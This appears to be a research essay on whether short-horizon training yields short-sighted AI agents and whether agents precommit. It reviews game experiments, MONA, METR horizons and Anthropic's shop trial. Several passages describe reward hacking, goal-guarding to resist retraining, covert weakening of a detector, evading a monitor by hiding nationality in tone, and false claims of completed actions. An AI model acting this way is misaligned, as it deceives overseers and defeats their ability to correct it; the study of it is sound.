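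Some evidence also suggests that moving first helps, even without a bond. In a simulated marketplace that Microsoft researchers built in late 2025, buying agents tended to take the first offer they received. This favors the fastest seller even if it can still withdraw or change its offer, so the result doesn't show whether commitment itself helps. To isolate the effect of commitment, researchers would have to send the same offer at the same moment in two forms, one that the seller can revise and one that it can't, and compare how buyers respond.

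### What prompts in small games can show

The wording of a prompt can matter more than the payoffs it describes. In GT-HarmBench, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated with each other in 98 percent of the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the copies never both cooperated. Adding the payoffs to the stories lowered the share of socially best outcomes across 14 models by 10.6 percentage points. A model that keeps a promise in a story about arms control might therefore break it when the same situation is presented as a table of payoffs, even if the model's time horizon hasn't changed.

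None of these experiments lets a model bind itself unilaterally, as Schelling's buyer does. An easily built test could offer a model playing Chicken a public bond that costs 1 now and gains 2 in an encounter *k* rounds later, and state the chance that the game ends after each round. At a 10 percent chance, the bond is worth buying if the encounter is at most six rounds away. At 25 percent the limit is two rounds, and at 75 percent the bond is never worthwhile. A model that followed this pattern could calculate when to precommit, and would probably precommit for an operator who gave it a long-term goal.

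Even then, the test would show only how the model handles a horizon that someone has given it. Removing the ending probability from the prompt wouldn't reveal the model's own horizon either, because the model might just do what people usually do in such games. A more useful comparison would keep the cost and the later gain the same but pay the gain to a stranger. If the model bought the bond equally often, it would probably be following a learned idea of sensible play rather than seeking its own later reward.

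## Experiments on whether short-episode training produces a short-sighted agent

A finished model's answers reveal little about how far ahead it looks, so other researchers limit how far ahead reward counts during training and then check whether the resulting agent is short-sighted.

Training on short episodes may not produce a short-sighted agent, because different goals can earn the same reward in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, cite the example of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

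The same thing can happen with an agent's horizon. Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit of reward in one episode to bind itself, and gain 10 in the next from its rivals' reactions. If such offers come up in training, an agent that accepts them earns 1 less in that episode than one that refuses, so training teaches it to refuse. If they never come up, an agent that cares about later episodes earns as much as one that doesn't, so training doesn't favor either. The agent may then receive its first offer only after release.

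### Goals that reach past the episode

A far-sighted goal could form before reinforcement learning begins, while a language model learns to predict text or during any training developers may then do to give it a consistent character. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, a post on LessWrong, considers models that want reward for its own sake, which some might want only for the current episode and others for every copy of the same model. People usually write about an AI by its model name, as though all its copies were one thing, and character training can strengthen that idea. A model that thought of itself this way would count reward earned by copies in later episodes as its own.

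The post offers one piece of evidence, which it calls weak. Researchers built a model to reward hack, which means earning high reward in ways its designers wouldn't want. When they asked it to write a prompt for detecting reward hacking, it reasoned about how to weaken the detector without anyone noticing, even though nobody would apply the detector to that episode. Because they built the model to misbehave, its behavior doesn't show how often such motives arise in ordinary training.

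A far-sighted goal could also form during reinforcement learning, and Carlsmith thinks this is somewhat more likely when episodes are long. Month-long episodes don't directly train an agent to care about the year five trillion, but they give it practice in predicting and weighing distant consequences, which might make a longer-term goal easier to acquire. He also suspects that an agent trained to care about a month would come to care about the indefinite future more easily than one trained to care about five minutes. He calls this intuition very hazy and says he can't justify it.

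Designers may even try to produce a far-sighted agent from short episodes. A company that wants a model to maximise next year's profit doesn't have time to run many year-long episodes, so it might reward each action immediately, based on the profit it expects the action to bring. The model might then come to want the profit, or it might just learn to please its evaluators. Carlsmith warns that people who judge actions in advance may not be able to tell a strategy that only makes money from one that also does a lot of harm elsewhere. They could therefore instil a long-term goal they didn't intend.

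### What training does to an agent that gives up reward

Training works against a far-sighted goal whenever pursuing it lowers reward within the episode. Carlsmith points out that this holds for five-minute and year-long episodes alike. The strength of this pressure depends on how often the agent faces this trade-off.

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* gives examples of training that would create these trades. In one method, a model finishes a task and is then rewarded, in a separate episode, for giving an honest account of what it did. A model that cares about all its copies might conceal a reward hack so that developers don't fix the flaw, and would then score lower on honesty. In another example, several copies work on the same software and each earns reward for its own part, so a copy that stopped to help another would have less time for its own work. According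 to the post, current training mostly lacks such contact between episodes, so far-sighted motives could survive because they never reduce the model's reward.

Where the pressure does exist, it can change a model's goal or teach the model to hide that goal. A model that understands its training could maximize its reward in each episode so that training doesn't change its goal, then pursue the goal later. The post calls this "goal-guarding". *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes a similar case, in which a model reasons that it will please its overseers now to accomplish something else later. Researchers have also observed a language model considering how its answers would affect its later training.

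The LessWrong post gives reasons to expect either outcome. The two kinds of reward-seeker differ only in whose reward they count, so a small change to a model's parameters might turn one into the other. A model that counts other copies' reward is also constantly tempted to help them, and if it gives in, it will make mistakes that training can correct. On the other hand, a model that wants to reach users, unlike one that cares only about the current episode, has a reason to pass its developers' inspections. For reward-seeking models in the near future, the post tentatively assigns 55 percent to wanting reward only within the episode, 25 percent to a wider goal with goal-guarding, and 20 percent to a wider goal without it.

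If those guesses are right, nearly half of reward-seeking models would have some reason to accept a bond that benefits them in a later episode. Goal-guarding models would refuse the bond in training, where accepting it lowers their reward, but might accept it in deployment. A model that refuses to bind itself in a test could therefore still be goal-guarding, unless it believes the test is real deployment.

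### A prisoner's dilemma against one's next self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ran an early experiment on whether short-sighted training works even in the simplest case. They were concerned about programs that recommend news, which can predict clicks better by learning what readers like or by changing readers to make them easier to predict. A program that ignores the future should have no reason to change its readers, since that only helps with later predictions.

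In their test, an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own previous action, which it can't see. The table gives the agent's reward at each step.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last step** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last step** | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the present reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −0.5. Cooperating is like buying a bond for 0.5 that pays 1 at the next step, so it is worthwhile only if the discount factor γ exceeds 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, which should make the agent defect.

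Short-episode training with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, almost always produced a short-sighted agent. This is the paper's best evidence that short-sighted training can produce short-sighted behavior.

Adding population-based training changed the result. This method trains many agents in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each agent still learned with γ = 0, and selection was based only on reward on the last step of each interval. Yet the agents often learned to cooperate, especially when the population was large and selection was frequent.

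Krueger and colleagues found two explanations. The first is that selection can work over a longer period than the agents' own learning. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over the last *T* steps, cooperation appeared only if *T* was greater than 1.

The second explanation is needed because population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected after every step. An agent that is cooperating now probably also cooperated one step ago, so it is collecting the benefit. Suppose five agents all cooperate and get 0, and one of them switches to defecting. The defector gets 0.5 for one step, and selection may copy it. But at the next step it gets −0.5, because it is playing against its own earlier defection. The agents that kept cooperating still get 0, so selection then favors them. The effect resembles evidential reasoning, although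 these agents don't reason.

#### A short-sighted method that learned to cooperate

Correlation also misled Q-learning, another standard method, even with no outer loop. A Q-learning agent with γ = 0 estimates the reward from each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. The agent in the experiment chose at random 10 percent of the time, and in 10 of 30 runs it ended up cooperating most of the time.

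This happens because the estimates depend on what the agent has been doing. If it defected and cooperated equally often, in random order, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, so it would correctly prefer to defect. But when the estimate for defecting becomes higher, the agent defects many times in a row. Nearly all those defections follow another defection and earn −0.5, so the estimate falls and the agent returns to cooperating. In the cooperative runs, both estimates stayed around −0.07.

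In these runs, Krueger and colleagues gave the agent a false memory of getting −0.5 for defecting and began the game as though it had just cooperated. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. Once it began cooperating, it kept doing so in runs of 50,000 steps.

### Moving agents between environments

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping. They placed each agent in its own copy of the environment and moved every agent to the next copy after each step. The benefit of an agent's cooperation then goes to the next agent to arrive in that copy. Because that agent is a competitor, selection no longer favors cooperation.

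Context swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without selection, and it stopped every Q-learning run from settling on cooperation. It worked less well with only ten agents and selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

Context swapping failed in a more complicated test, a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article made them more interested in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training, which selected programs for accuracy, made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce these changes. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable here because the copies of the service become different from one another, so the best recommendations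 in one copy may be wrong in another.

The remedy can also fail for commitment, because it works only if the benefit stays behind in the environment. If an agent earns a reputation for never yielding, and its new rivals can look up that reputation, moving the agent to a new market doesn't remove the benefit. Selection could then favor an agent that gives up reward to build such a reputation, even if the agent's own learning ignores the future.

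These agents were also tiny. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a REINFORCE agent's whole policy was one number, its probability of defecting. Developers of large models run a similar outer loop when they train several versions and keep the one that performs best, but Carlsmith notes that such selection may be much weaker than the pressure from ordinary learning updates. The experiment shows that selection can restore far-sighted behavior, but not how much selection a large model would need.

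### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Later work has moved on to language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, at Google DeepMind, wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps that together earn reward for something its designers wouldn't want. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Instead of learning from the discounted total of present and later rewards, a MONA agent learns at each step from

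R₁ + A₁

where R₁ is the immediate reward and A₁ is an overseer's judgment of how much the step will help later on. Reward from later steps never affects the learning of earlier ones, so the agent learns to plan ahead only in ways the overseer thinks are useful. On the podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner, one of the method's developers, described the aim as getting AI systems to pursue only strategies that people can understand and oversee.

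Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Two of the environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and had two steps per episode.

In the first experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model rewarded tests for being correct, but not for covering the problem thoroughly. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy, correct tests, and then code that passed them but did badly on independent tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward in training, but its code did better on the independent tests.

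In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided from the summary alone whether to accept it. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. By design, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Swapping only the nationality made its decisions much worse. With MONA, the swap made little difference, and the model did about as well as it could without information about nationality.

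In the third, Camera Dropbox, a simulated agent pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera with one box and then collect reward for both. With MONA, the agent pushed in a single box.

In each comparison, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards affected training on earlier steps. The results are therefore good evidence that shortening the horizon in training changes behavior. They don't show what the agents would do if offered a benefit that came after the episode, because no environment included one.

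The researchers found another sign that the model's starting habits mattered. In one loan experiment, they accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality. The model still hid the nationality, probably because it already tended not to mention nationality before training.

#### When two agents could have cooperated

Farquhar and colleagues also built an environment that bears more directly on commitment, but left it out of their main results. In it, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each earned the difference between its own limit and the price it paid, and each had the higher limit in half the auctions.

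Suppose the limits are 10 and 8. If both agents bid up to their limits, the one with the higher limit wins at about 8 and gains 2. If the other agent stands aside, the winner can pay almost nothing and gain nearly 10. Two agents that take turns standing aside each average almost 5 per auction, compared with 1 if they always compete. But the agent that stands aside benefits only in a later auction.

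The researchers expected ordinary training over the whole series to produce such turn-taking, and they expected MONA, with a horizon of one auction, to prevent it. The MONA agents competed up to their limits. The agents with ordinary training tried coordinating, and some signalled their limits through their opening bids, 0.0001 for a high limit and 0.01 for a low one. Their rewards rose for a while, but they too ended up competing, which the researchers attribute to their training set-up. Since both methods led to the same result, the experiment doesn't show whether a short horizon prevents agents from making such deals.

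### What the overseer may look at

The overseer has to judge a step by whether it seems useful, without seeing what happens afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues tested the effect of breaking this rule in the loan environment. They passed the summary to a frozen copy of the model, which made the loan decision, and rewarded the summary according to the result. The reward hack returned, even though the model was still learning from one step at a time. It again hid nationality in the summary's tone, and the frozen copy detected it.

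The paper describes a range of ways to construct approval. At the safest end, overseers consider how they would finish the task themselves and whether the agent's step would help. Next, they predict how useful the step will be if the agent continues the task. At the other end, they let the agent finish the task in the real world and use the final reward as the approval, which is the same as ordinary training.

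Safer approval limits what the agent can learn. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in a game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took it for a blunder, so overseers judging moves in advance would have discouraged it. An agent trained with MONA can still surpass people in principle. If approval measures exactly how well an expert would do after each step, the agent does at least as well as the expert, and with perfect approval it finds the best possible strategy. The researchers don't recommend MONA for present systems, because they think people can still detect most reward hacking. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as writing code that just returns the answers the tests expect.

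*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested approval from two simple trained classifiers instead of a perfect overseer. One classifier predicted whether an action belonged to the intended behavior and the other whether it belonged to the hack. The approval was the difference between their outputs.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
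| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the original researchers released, so they confirm the published contrast without repeating the full training. Heath's own runs lasted 768 to 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random starting point. An agent that fails at almost everything has little chance to hack, as Heath acknowledges, so the zero in the last row may only mean that the agent hadn't learned much.

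### Would a MONA agent bind itself?

A MONA agent binds itself only when the overseer's approval makes up for the loss. In Chicken, suppose that posting a bond lowers the agent's payoff by 1 now and raises it from 2 to 4 one step later. An ordinary agent with γ = 0.9 values the gain at 1.8 and posts the bond. A MONA agent without approval counts only the loss of 1 and refuses. If the overseer thinks the rival will notice the bond with probability *s*, and gives approval equal to the expected gain, the approval is worth 2*s*. The agent then binds itself if *s* is above one half, as a careful overseer would want.

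An agent trained with MONA can therefore still learn to precommit, but the foresight this requires has to come from the overseer. The agent buys bonds that aren't worthwhile if the overseer overestimates how often rivals notice them, and it doesn't learn to buy a valuable bond if the overseer doesn't recognize its value. The agent would also have trouble learning to exploit a rival as the shapers described earlier did, by cooperating for many rounds and then turning on it, unless the overseer approved of the plan.

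Carrying out a commitment also depends on the overseer's approval. Suppose the agent has announced that it will go straight but can still swerve, and the rival goes straight too. Swerving earns 1 and crashing earns 0, so the agent keeps its word only if the overseer's approval for crashing exceeds the approval for swerving by more than 1. An overseer who cares about the agent's reputation might give that much, but one who hates crashes won't. A clever rival would therefore study the overseer to find out whether the agent would keep its word.

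The agent can get around the overseer in several ways. It needs no approval for a bond that pays off within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to keep steps short enough for people to judge, which would make such bonds less common. They also prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its approval, so it might learn to exaggerate how much a bond will achieve. If approval depends on the actual outcome, the agent can again learn commitments that no person understands.

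The method also doesn't guarantee that the agent will be short-sighted in use. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacking, but that a model with an instilled character might still do it. Training on approval could itself create a longer-term goal, as in Carlsmith's example of a company that rewards actions according to its forecast of next year's profit. After training, there may be nobody grading each step, and a model that has learned to value good bargains may agree to one that its overseer would have rejected.

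### Promises of reward from far away

Even a model that cares only about the reward for its present action might respond to someone who promises to reward it much later. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an article from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, raises this possibility for models that want reward or something similar. Such models often take little to satisfy, so outsiders might easily persuade one to act against its developers. The article suggests that they might even do this by offering incentives from outside the AI project. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares such a model to a hungry dog, which obeys its trainer when that is the best way to get food but is less obedient if it can find food elsewhere.

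A promise of reward after the episode could influence even a model with a short horizon, if the model wants the highest final reward for its present action and people can revise that reward after further checks. Whoever controls the record years later could raise or lower the reward for what the model does today, so the model would have a reason to please them. A discount factor of 0 doesn't prevent this, because the revised reward still belongs to the present step.

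The same reasoning applies to models that optimise for a single action instead of a whole episode. *Fitness-Seekers*, Redwood Research's other article on the subject, calls these models "return-on-the-action seekers" and describes them as less likely to try to take power than models that seek reward over the episode. However, a distant promise could influence them too if the return on an action can change later.

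Whether the promise works depends on its size and on how believable it is. Suppose the model gets a reward of 1 for doing its assigned task, and an outsider promises it *R* for refusing. If the model assigns probability *p* to the outsider gaining control of the reward and keeping the promise, refusing is worthwhile only if *pR* exceeds 1. At *p* = 0.001, the outsider has to promise more than 1,000. If rewards can't exceed 1, no promise can draw the model away from a task it is sure to complete. But a model that expects only 0.2 from a hard task would refuse it for a promised reward of 1 if *p* exceeded 0.2.

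The outsider also has to make the promise credible. Once the model has refused, the outsider gains nothing by delivering the reward, unless doing so helps to persuade later models or the outsider has already committed to it. Developers can make such a promise more convincingly because they already control the reward. Rival outsiders may promise reward for opposite actions, and their offers would then partly cancel out.

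Developers could also include promises of distant reward in training and reward the model only for its assigned task. A model that gave up present reward for such a promise would do worse, so it would learn to ignore it. This training may not carry over to real promises if the model can tell that the training ones are fake.

Some evidence supports the assumption that models seek reward. According to Redwood Research's 2026 summary of *Towards understanding score-seeking in LLMs*, models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appear to engage in reward hacking because it raises their score. This doesn't establish that they would act on a stranger's promise. Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by instilling contrasting beliefs in models, and a similar experiment could test whether distant incentives affect behavior. Researchers could lead one copy of a model to believe that its scores are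 final and another to believe that somebody will revise them years later, then see whether the second copy acts to please the future reviser.

If models respond in this way, short-sightedness protects them less against distant threats than it seemed to. Suppose a rival demands 1 unit of reward now and could later get the current episode's reward lowered by 10. The agent would give in whenever it thought the chance of that reduction was above one in ten.

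## Deployed systems: long tasks, memory and operators who bind their agents

Even if short-episode training produces a short-sighted agent, people may use it in conditions that training never covered, such as working for hours, keeping notes between sessions, or dealing with the same customers for months. A rival then has more time to respond to a bond while the agent's operator, the person or company running it, still benefits. The agent itself may or may not count that benefit.

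### How long a task an agent can complete

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares them by the length of software task they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), this figure rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* puts it at about 16 hours for the later Claude Mythos Preview.

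The highest figures are uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set. When METR (2026) released the set, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

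METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article also reports that models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Deciding whether to precommit takes this kind of judgment, since an agent can't automatically check whether a rival will notice a bond and give way.

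Models also do worse on real work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents have an 80 percent success rate on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and nine minutes inside Google. Mythos Preview has the same success rate on METR tasks of four hours.

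None of these figures measures how far ahead a model values outcomes, although METR calls its measure a "time horizon". An agent trained with MONA, which learns from one step at a time, could in principle complete a very long task if its overseer approved each useful step, and an agent that could manage only five-minute tasks might still value outcomes a year away.

Task length doesn't measure how long an agent works either. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At four times human speed, an agent would finish a task that takes a person 16 hours in four hours, before a supplier who replies the next morning has answered.

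### What long tasks, memory and repeated dealings change

The effect of a longer task depends on how the agent is short-sighted. If it counts everything in its current task equally and nothing afterwards, a month-long task gives it a month-long horizon, and a bond can be worthwhile even if the rival takes weeks to respond. If it discounts each step, a longer task doesn't change the weight it puts on a response 100 steps away. Such an agent's horizon in hours shrinks to a tenth if its software splits the same work into ten times as many steps.

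Remembering what it announced last week doesn't give an agent a reason to care what happens next week. Suppose an agent reads its own note, "no more discounts", and a customer asks for one. Granting the discount earns the agent 1 in this session, while refusing would bring in 5 over the following month because customers would stop asking. An agent that counts only the current session grants the discount even though it remembers the policy, because the 5 matters only to its operator.

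The same is true when an agent meets its counterparts again. If they remember how it behaved, it starts each session with the reputation it earned in earlier ones, but an agent that cares only about the current session has no reason to give anything up to preserve that reputation. In Chicken, a reputation for going straight can still survive as long as other drivers swerve, because the agent then has no reason to swerve. But if another driver tests it by going straight, the short-sighted agent swerves and loses that reputation. Memory and repeated dealings therefore bring the rival's response within the operator's horizon but don't extend the agent's horizon.

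Training on longer tasks can change the agent's own horizon. If developers reward an agent for a month's profit, customers' reactions to its pricing policy in the first week affect its reward. Carlsmith suspects that longer episodes also make it easier for goals that reach past the episode to form. So far, reinforcement learning has brought the most progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's report. An agent could therefore train on very long programming tasks without learning how a bond affects a rival.

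### Keeping to a policy for weeks

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, tested this kind of persistence by having Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees, over Slack. It had note-taking tools because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once.

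Customers talked the agent into giving them many discount codes and several free items. One employee asked why it offered a 25 percent employee discount when almost all its customers were employees. The agent then announced a plan to simplify its prices and eliminate discount codes. Anthropic reports that the agent went back to offering the codes "within days".

The agent's announcement did not bind it, because it could still issue codes whenever a customer asked. Removing the tool for issuing them or requiring a manager's password would have bound it. Without such a restriction, customers gain by asking repeatedly. If an agent gives in to one request in ten, a customer who asks twenty times has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one discount.

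The lapse is weak evidence that the agent was short-sighted. Anthropic suspects that the agent's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests, and says that learning and memory were substantial challenges. An agent that cared about the shop's profit for the whole year could have behaved the same way if its plan had dropped out of its context window. Separating these explanations would require checking whether the agent still had the plan in its context window when it issued the next code.

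#### A manager that shared the agent's weaknesses

The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and better tools. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, look up past dealings with customers, set itself reminders, and take payment before ordering. Taking payment first committed the customers, which protected the shop from people who ordered something and then didn't pay.

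Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, which told the shopkeeper that all financial decisions needed its approval and that no price could fall below a 50 percent margin. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that discounts then fell by about 80 percent and free items by half. But the chief executive approved the shopkeeper's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the whole price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it.

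Schelling's house buyer needs to bet with someone who will not release him from the bet. The shopkeeper reported to another copy of the same underlying model, which Anthropic found had many of the same deficiencies. Customers could also still get money through refunds and credits, which the tighter control on discounts did not cover.

Forcing the shopkeeper to follow procedures worked better. It had to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them for a new product, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waits. The shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks. It's unclear how much of this was due to the procedures, because Anthropic also changed the models, tools and prompts over the same period, and employees grew tired of pressing for deals. When reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* took over testing, they found new ways to get free items.

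#### Did the agent ever bind itself?

Neither of Anthropic's accounts describes the shopkeeper binding itself on its own initiative to influence a rival, customer or supplier. Three episodes come close.

The agent once imagined a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". The threat was an attempt to pressure a supplier, but the agent did nothing to commit itself to carrying it out.

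In the second phase, an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The chief executive was ready to agree on 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the market price rose and the engineer paying it if the price fell. At $0.80 a pound, the top of the range the agent had found, the shop would have lost $60. The agents dropped the plan when another employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. They had been willing to accept a binding obligation, but a customer suggested it, and it wasn't meant to change anyone's behavior.

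The shopkeeper's plan to stop offering discount codes came closest to a precommitment, because it would work only if customers stopped asking for them. But an employee prompted the plan, and nothing enforced it.

The shop trials cover only one business, whose supplier was helping to run the experiment and whose closest competitor was a fridge of free drinks. Many of its customers were trying to trick it, and Anthropic chose which episodes to publish. The absence of self-binding in these trials therefore tells us little about agents that companies use in real negotiations, where the logs are usually private. Still, the trials offer no documented case of a deployed agent precommitting unprompted. The experiments on contracts and promises don't provide one either, because their designers supplied the commitments or the means of making them.

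### Promises that an agent has no means of keeping

An agent's promise can also fail because its software gives it no way to act later. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that offers to remind someone tomorrow, although it won't run again until the person writes to it.

In one study, researchers sent 293 requests, such as reminders and callbacks, to four small open models with different sets of tools. A reply failed if it promised something impossible, claimed to have done something the model hadn't done, or made a feasible promise without using the tool needed to keep it.

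| Tools available to the model | Replies that failed |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a calculator | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory that lasts between sessions | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to pass requests to human staff | 23.7% |

Memory was a common source of false claims. In 10.4 percent of replies with the memory tools available, the model said it had saved a preference when it had not.

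The exact rates depend on how Tang and colleagues chose and judged the requests. They wrote just over half of the requests because people rarely ask chatbots to act later. On the requests taken from real voice-assistant commands, models with no tools failed only 26.2 percent of the time. The model they used to judge the replies was also stricter than their human annotators. If every such disagreement counts in the tested models' favor, the 45.9 percent falls to 31.5 percent.

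OpenAI's larger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4 percent of replies without tools, mostly because it admitted that it couldn't do what the user asked. That figure may be too low, since GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the replies.

Tang and colleagues tried three remedies. Telling the open models the facts about their software reduced their failure rate to 25 percent when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Instructing them to use the right tool or decline prevented more failures, but models with a scheduler also refused more requests they could have met. Having the model rewrite any reply that a checking program flagged prevented the most failures, with a smaller increase in refusals. None of the remedies reliably got models to use the tools they had.

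These results give a rival reason to check an agent's promises against its software. A rival who knows that the agent has no scheduler can ignore its threat to cancel an order on Friday. A scheduler would only run the agent again on Friday, when the agent could still decide not to cancel. To bind itself, the agent would need a tool that cancels the order automatically, or one that places money with a third party who keeps it if the agent backs down.

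Training an agent on immediate approval might also encourage promises like these, since the user is pleased when the agent makes them and finds out only later that nothing happened. Tang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### Programs that serve their owners as bonds

An agent with no foresight can still be a useful commitment device for an operator who plans ahead. The operator chooses the agent's program, rivals learn how it behaves, and the operator benefits.

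Suppose two shops sell similar goods that cost them nothing, and the number of units each sells is 12 minus twice its own price plus the other shop's price. If they set prices at the same time, each charges 4 and earns 32. Now suppose shop A installs pricing software that resets its price every hour to whatever earns the most in that hour, which is 3 plus a quarter of shop B's price. Shop B changes its price once a week and knows that if it charges more, A will too. B's best price is then about 4.29, and A's software responds with about 4.07. A earns 33.2 and B earns 32.1, so both earn more than before, and their customers pay higher prices.

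A's program considers only the present hour, so its γ is 0. A still gains by committing to it, because B can rely on how it will respond.

*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) documents that software of this kind lets some online retailers change prices more often than their rivals and respond automatically when rivals change theirs. In the paper's model, this technology can raise prices above the ordinary competitive level without an agreement between the firms. The pricing data can't show whether the retailers bought the software as a commitment or just to save work.

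A short-sighted program can bind its owner only to behavior that is the most profitable response at the time. Suppose shop A's program matches shop B's price. B then does best by charging 6, and each shop earns 36. But with B charging 6, A could earn 40.5 in the next hour by cutting its price to 4.5. A program with γ = 0 that maximises hourly profit would make the cut, and B, expecting this, would not charge 6. To commit to any other behavior, such as price matching, the owner needs a program that can't deviate.

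The program also has to be hard to persuade. A matching program takes no messages, so a rival cannot argue with it, much as nobody can argue with Schelling's unreachable negotiator. A language model that customers can talk to, like Anthropic's shopkeeper, is a poor commitment device unless its operator takes the decision away from it. Even if a rival cannot persuade the program, it can still try to persuade the owner to replace it.

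### Choosing an AI that can't defect

Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model people who choose an AI agent as a commitment device. Each person plays a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against a random stranger through one of two AIs. One AI can only cooperate, and the other can cooperate or defect. Ao and Wu assume that the choice costs nothing, that the restriction always holds, and that each person sees which AI the other has chosen before play begins.

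The population contains selfish people and conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation but defect if they expect the other person to. Nobody can see which type a stranger is. In the paper's illustration, two people get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at 6 instead of 3, and will cooperate without a restricted AI only if they think the other person is at least 50 percent likely to cooperate.

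Suppose 30 percent of people are conditional cooperators. Without the restricted AI, they are too rare to trust strangers, so everyone defects and gets 1. With it, Ao and Wu's formula implies that just over half of the conditional cooperators, or 16 percent of the population, adopt it. Other conditional cooperators see the restriction and cooperate with them, while selfish people see it and defect. The average material payoffs are:

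- 0.90 for people who choose the restricted AI;
- 1.32 for conditional cooperators who keep the unrestricted one;
- 1.64 for selfish people.

People who adopt the restricted AI accept a lower material payoff because they value mutual cooperation for its own sake. Ao and Wu assume that types with higher material payoffs become more common over time. Conditional cooperators therefore decline until they make up one-sixth of the population, at which point nobody chooses the restricted AI.

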